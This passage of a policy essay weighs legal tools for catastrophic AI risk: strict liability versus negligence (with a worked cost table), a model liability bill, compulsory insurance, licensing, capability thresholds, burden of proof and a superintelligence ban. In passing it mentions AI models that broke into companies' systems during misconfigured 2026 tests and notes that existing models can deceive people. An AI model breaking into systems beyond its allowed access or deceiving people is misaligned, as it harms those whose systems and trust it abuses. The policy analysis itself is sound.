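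Ramakrishnan's second example shows how weak that reason can be. A developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose among three levels of safety, and without any of them the chance of disaster is 2 percent. The developer's total below is the price of the safety measures plus its expected loss, assuming a court would hold it liable for a disaster. In a disaster, it can lose no more than the $5 billion it is worth.

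| Safety measures | Price | Remaining chance of disaster | Developer's total if liable | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive measures are clearly best for society as a whole, but neither liability rule would lead the developer to adopt them. Under strict liability, it would choose the basic measures. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would pay for its safety measures but not for any harm it caused. If courts considered the advanced measures reasonable, the developer would buy them for $50 million, because the basic measures would have an expected cost of $60 million, including the risk of bankruptcy. If courts required the comprehensive measures, which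 cost $200 million, it would choose the basic ones and accept that risk.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they failed to investigate or disclose harm, and could make executives personally liable if they had not hired independent auditors before a catastrophe. But he doubts that these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that independent bodies must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

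Some advocates still want strict liability in a statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that the institute published in July. Under the bill, a developer would be strictly liable if an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own or use contracts to pass the cost to its customers. A developer that published a model's weights would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

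The bill would free victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a developer's laboratory, and a legislature could pass it without arguing about the Restatement. But it applies only after a catastrophe, when Weil expects liability to stop working. OpenAI would probably have paid nothing under the bill for the break-ins of July 2026, which killed nobody.

### Compulsory insurance

Mandatory insurance could impose a cost on AI developers before any harm occurs. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability coverage that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. The requirement would apply to training as well as release, and a developer that could neither find an insurer nor show that it had enough money of its own could not proceed. Insurers would have to estimate the risk with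 their own money at stake, and no judge would have to decide whether the danger was imminent.

Insurers limit what they will pay, however. If a policy covers up to $10 billion and the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.2 percent, the insurer's expected payment is $20 million, and the premium would reflect that figure rather than the full expected loss of $2 billion. If the law required cover for the whole $1 trillion, probably nobody would sell it, and the requirement would amount to a ban that legislators had never openly voted for.

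Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant owners to buy insurance and caps their liability for an accident. Weil opposes a cap for AI because it would remove the developer's reason to worry about the disasters that matter most. He adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for an AI system of any capability. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider government approval as a backstop, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medicines.

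### Licenses, thresholds and the burden of proof

Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model above a certain size or ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023. The legislature would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the agency would decide whether a particular plan met that standard. A court would get involved mainly if the developer appealed a refusal. It would then review whether the agency had followed the statute and had good reasons, and would not have to find that a catastrophe was likely or imminent.

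Of the 2026 bills, the Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to this because it would require government approval before release. The *FRONTIER Act* would leave much of the judgment to private assessors, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have a federal program assess AI systems.

Weil objects to detailed regulation because developers understand their systems better than any agency could, so officials would make some rules too strict and others too lax. The agency might also come to depend on the companies it supervised, and large companies could survive delays that would ruin a small one. These are serious problems, but the knowledge gap is worse for courts. An agency can hire engineers and look at every developer's tests, while a judge hears from experts chosen by the two sides.

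Licensing and liability can also work together. In a 2016 article that Ramakrishnan cites, Matthew Scherer proposed that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI systems that a special agency had not certified as safe. A developer could skip certification and accept strict liability, so the proposal is less restrictive than a licensing law. But the threat of liability would again do little to deter developers from risking a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them.

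Capability thresholds would impose legal duties based on what a model can do, without requiring anyone to estimate the chance that it will be misused. For example, a statute might say that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must protect the weights against theft and may not release it without specified safeguards. Current state laws mostly use computing power to decide who is covered, because a developer knows that figure in advance. Ability is more closely tied to the danger, but nobody can measure it fully until the model exists. Developers also usually run the tests, so they have a reason to look less hard for results that would bring new duties.

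A legislature could also change who bears the burden of proof, which decides the outcome when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the law allows a risk of up to 0.1 percent, and credible estimates for a planned system run from 0.01 to 10 percent. On the same evidence, the developer may proceed if the government has to prove that the system is too dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough. Since 1938, drug makers have had to show that new medicines are safe before selling them in the United States, and Druzin and his coauthors want a similar rule for AI.

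Developers could not prove by testing alone that a system is safe from catastrophic failure. To be 95 percent confident that it fails catastrophically in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure (0.999^3,000 is about 5 percent). For 1 in 1 million, it would need about 3 million. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 did so in tests that their developers had misconfigured. For rare disasters, nuclear regulators also require a reasoned argument based on the plant's design. AI developers cannot yet explain how their models work well enough to offer an equivalent, so a strict burden of proof might stop frontier development until they could, which most supporters of the idea would regard as its purpose.

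### A ban on superintelligence

Under a ban, legislators would judge the probability of harm once, for everybody. They would decide that the danger from superintelligence is too great to accept at present, and a court would have to determine only whether a company was building it. The Sanders-Casar bill takes this approach for AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, as does the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

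The definition would be hard to apply because a system may be far better than people at mathematics but worse at running a shop. Deciding whether a system "could destroy humanity" would also require the forecast that the ban was supposed to make unnecessary. The bill's list of warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive people, is easier to test for but may cover too many systems, since existing models can already deceive. The draft treaty's limit on large training runs is easier to enforce, but it would gradually become less effective as training methods improve.

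A ban in one country would also leave its rivals free to continue. This is a larger version of the redressability problem Hunt had in Hawaii, and only an agreement among governments could solve it. Such agreements need inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union, which had helped sponsor it, secretly ran an enormous weapons program for years afterwards. Large data centers are easier to find than laboratories that grow bacteria, at least while frontier training needs so many chips.

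A mistaken ban would be harmful, and one imposed by treaty would be hard to undo. A ban with an expiry date would be safer in that respect, since legislators would have to re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

A ban or a licensing law would also help private plaintiffs. Elena's greatest difficulty, after standing, was finding a law that the developer was breaking. If a federal agency had to approve each large training run, and Congress gave people the right to challenge an approval, she would be in much the same position as the person living beside the planned dam. She could ask a judge to decide, before training began, whether the agency had done the required review.
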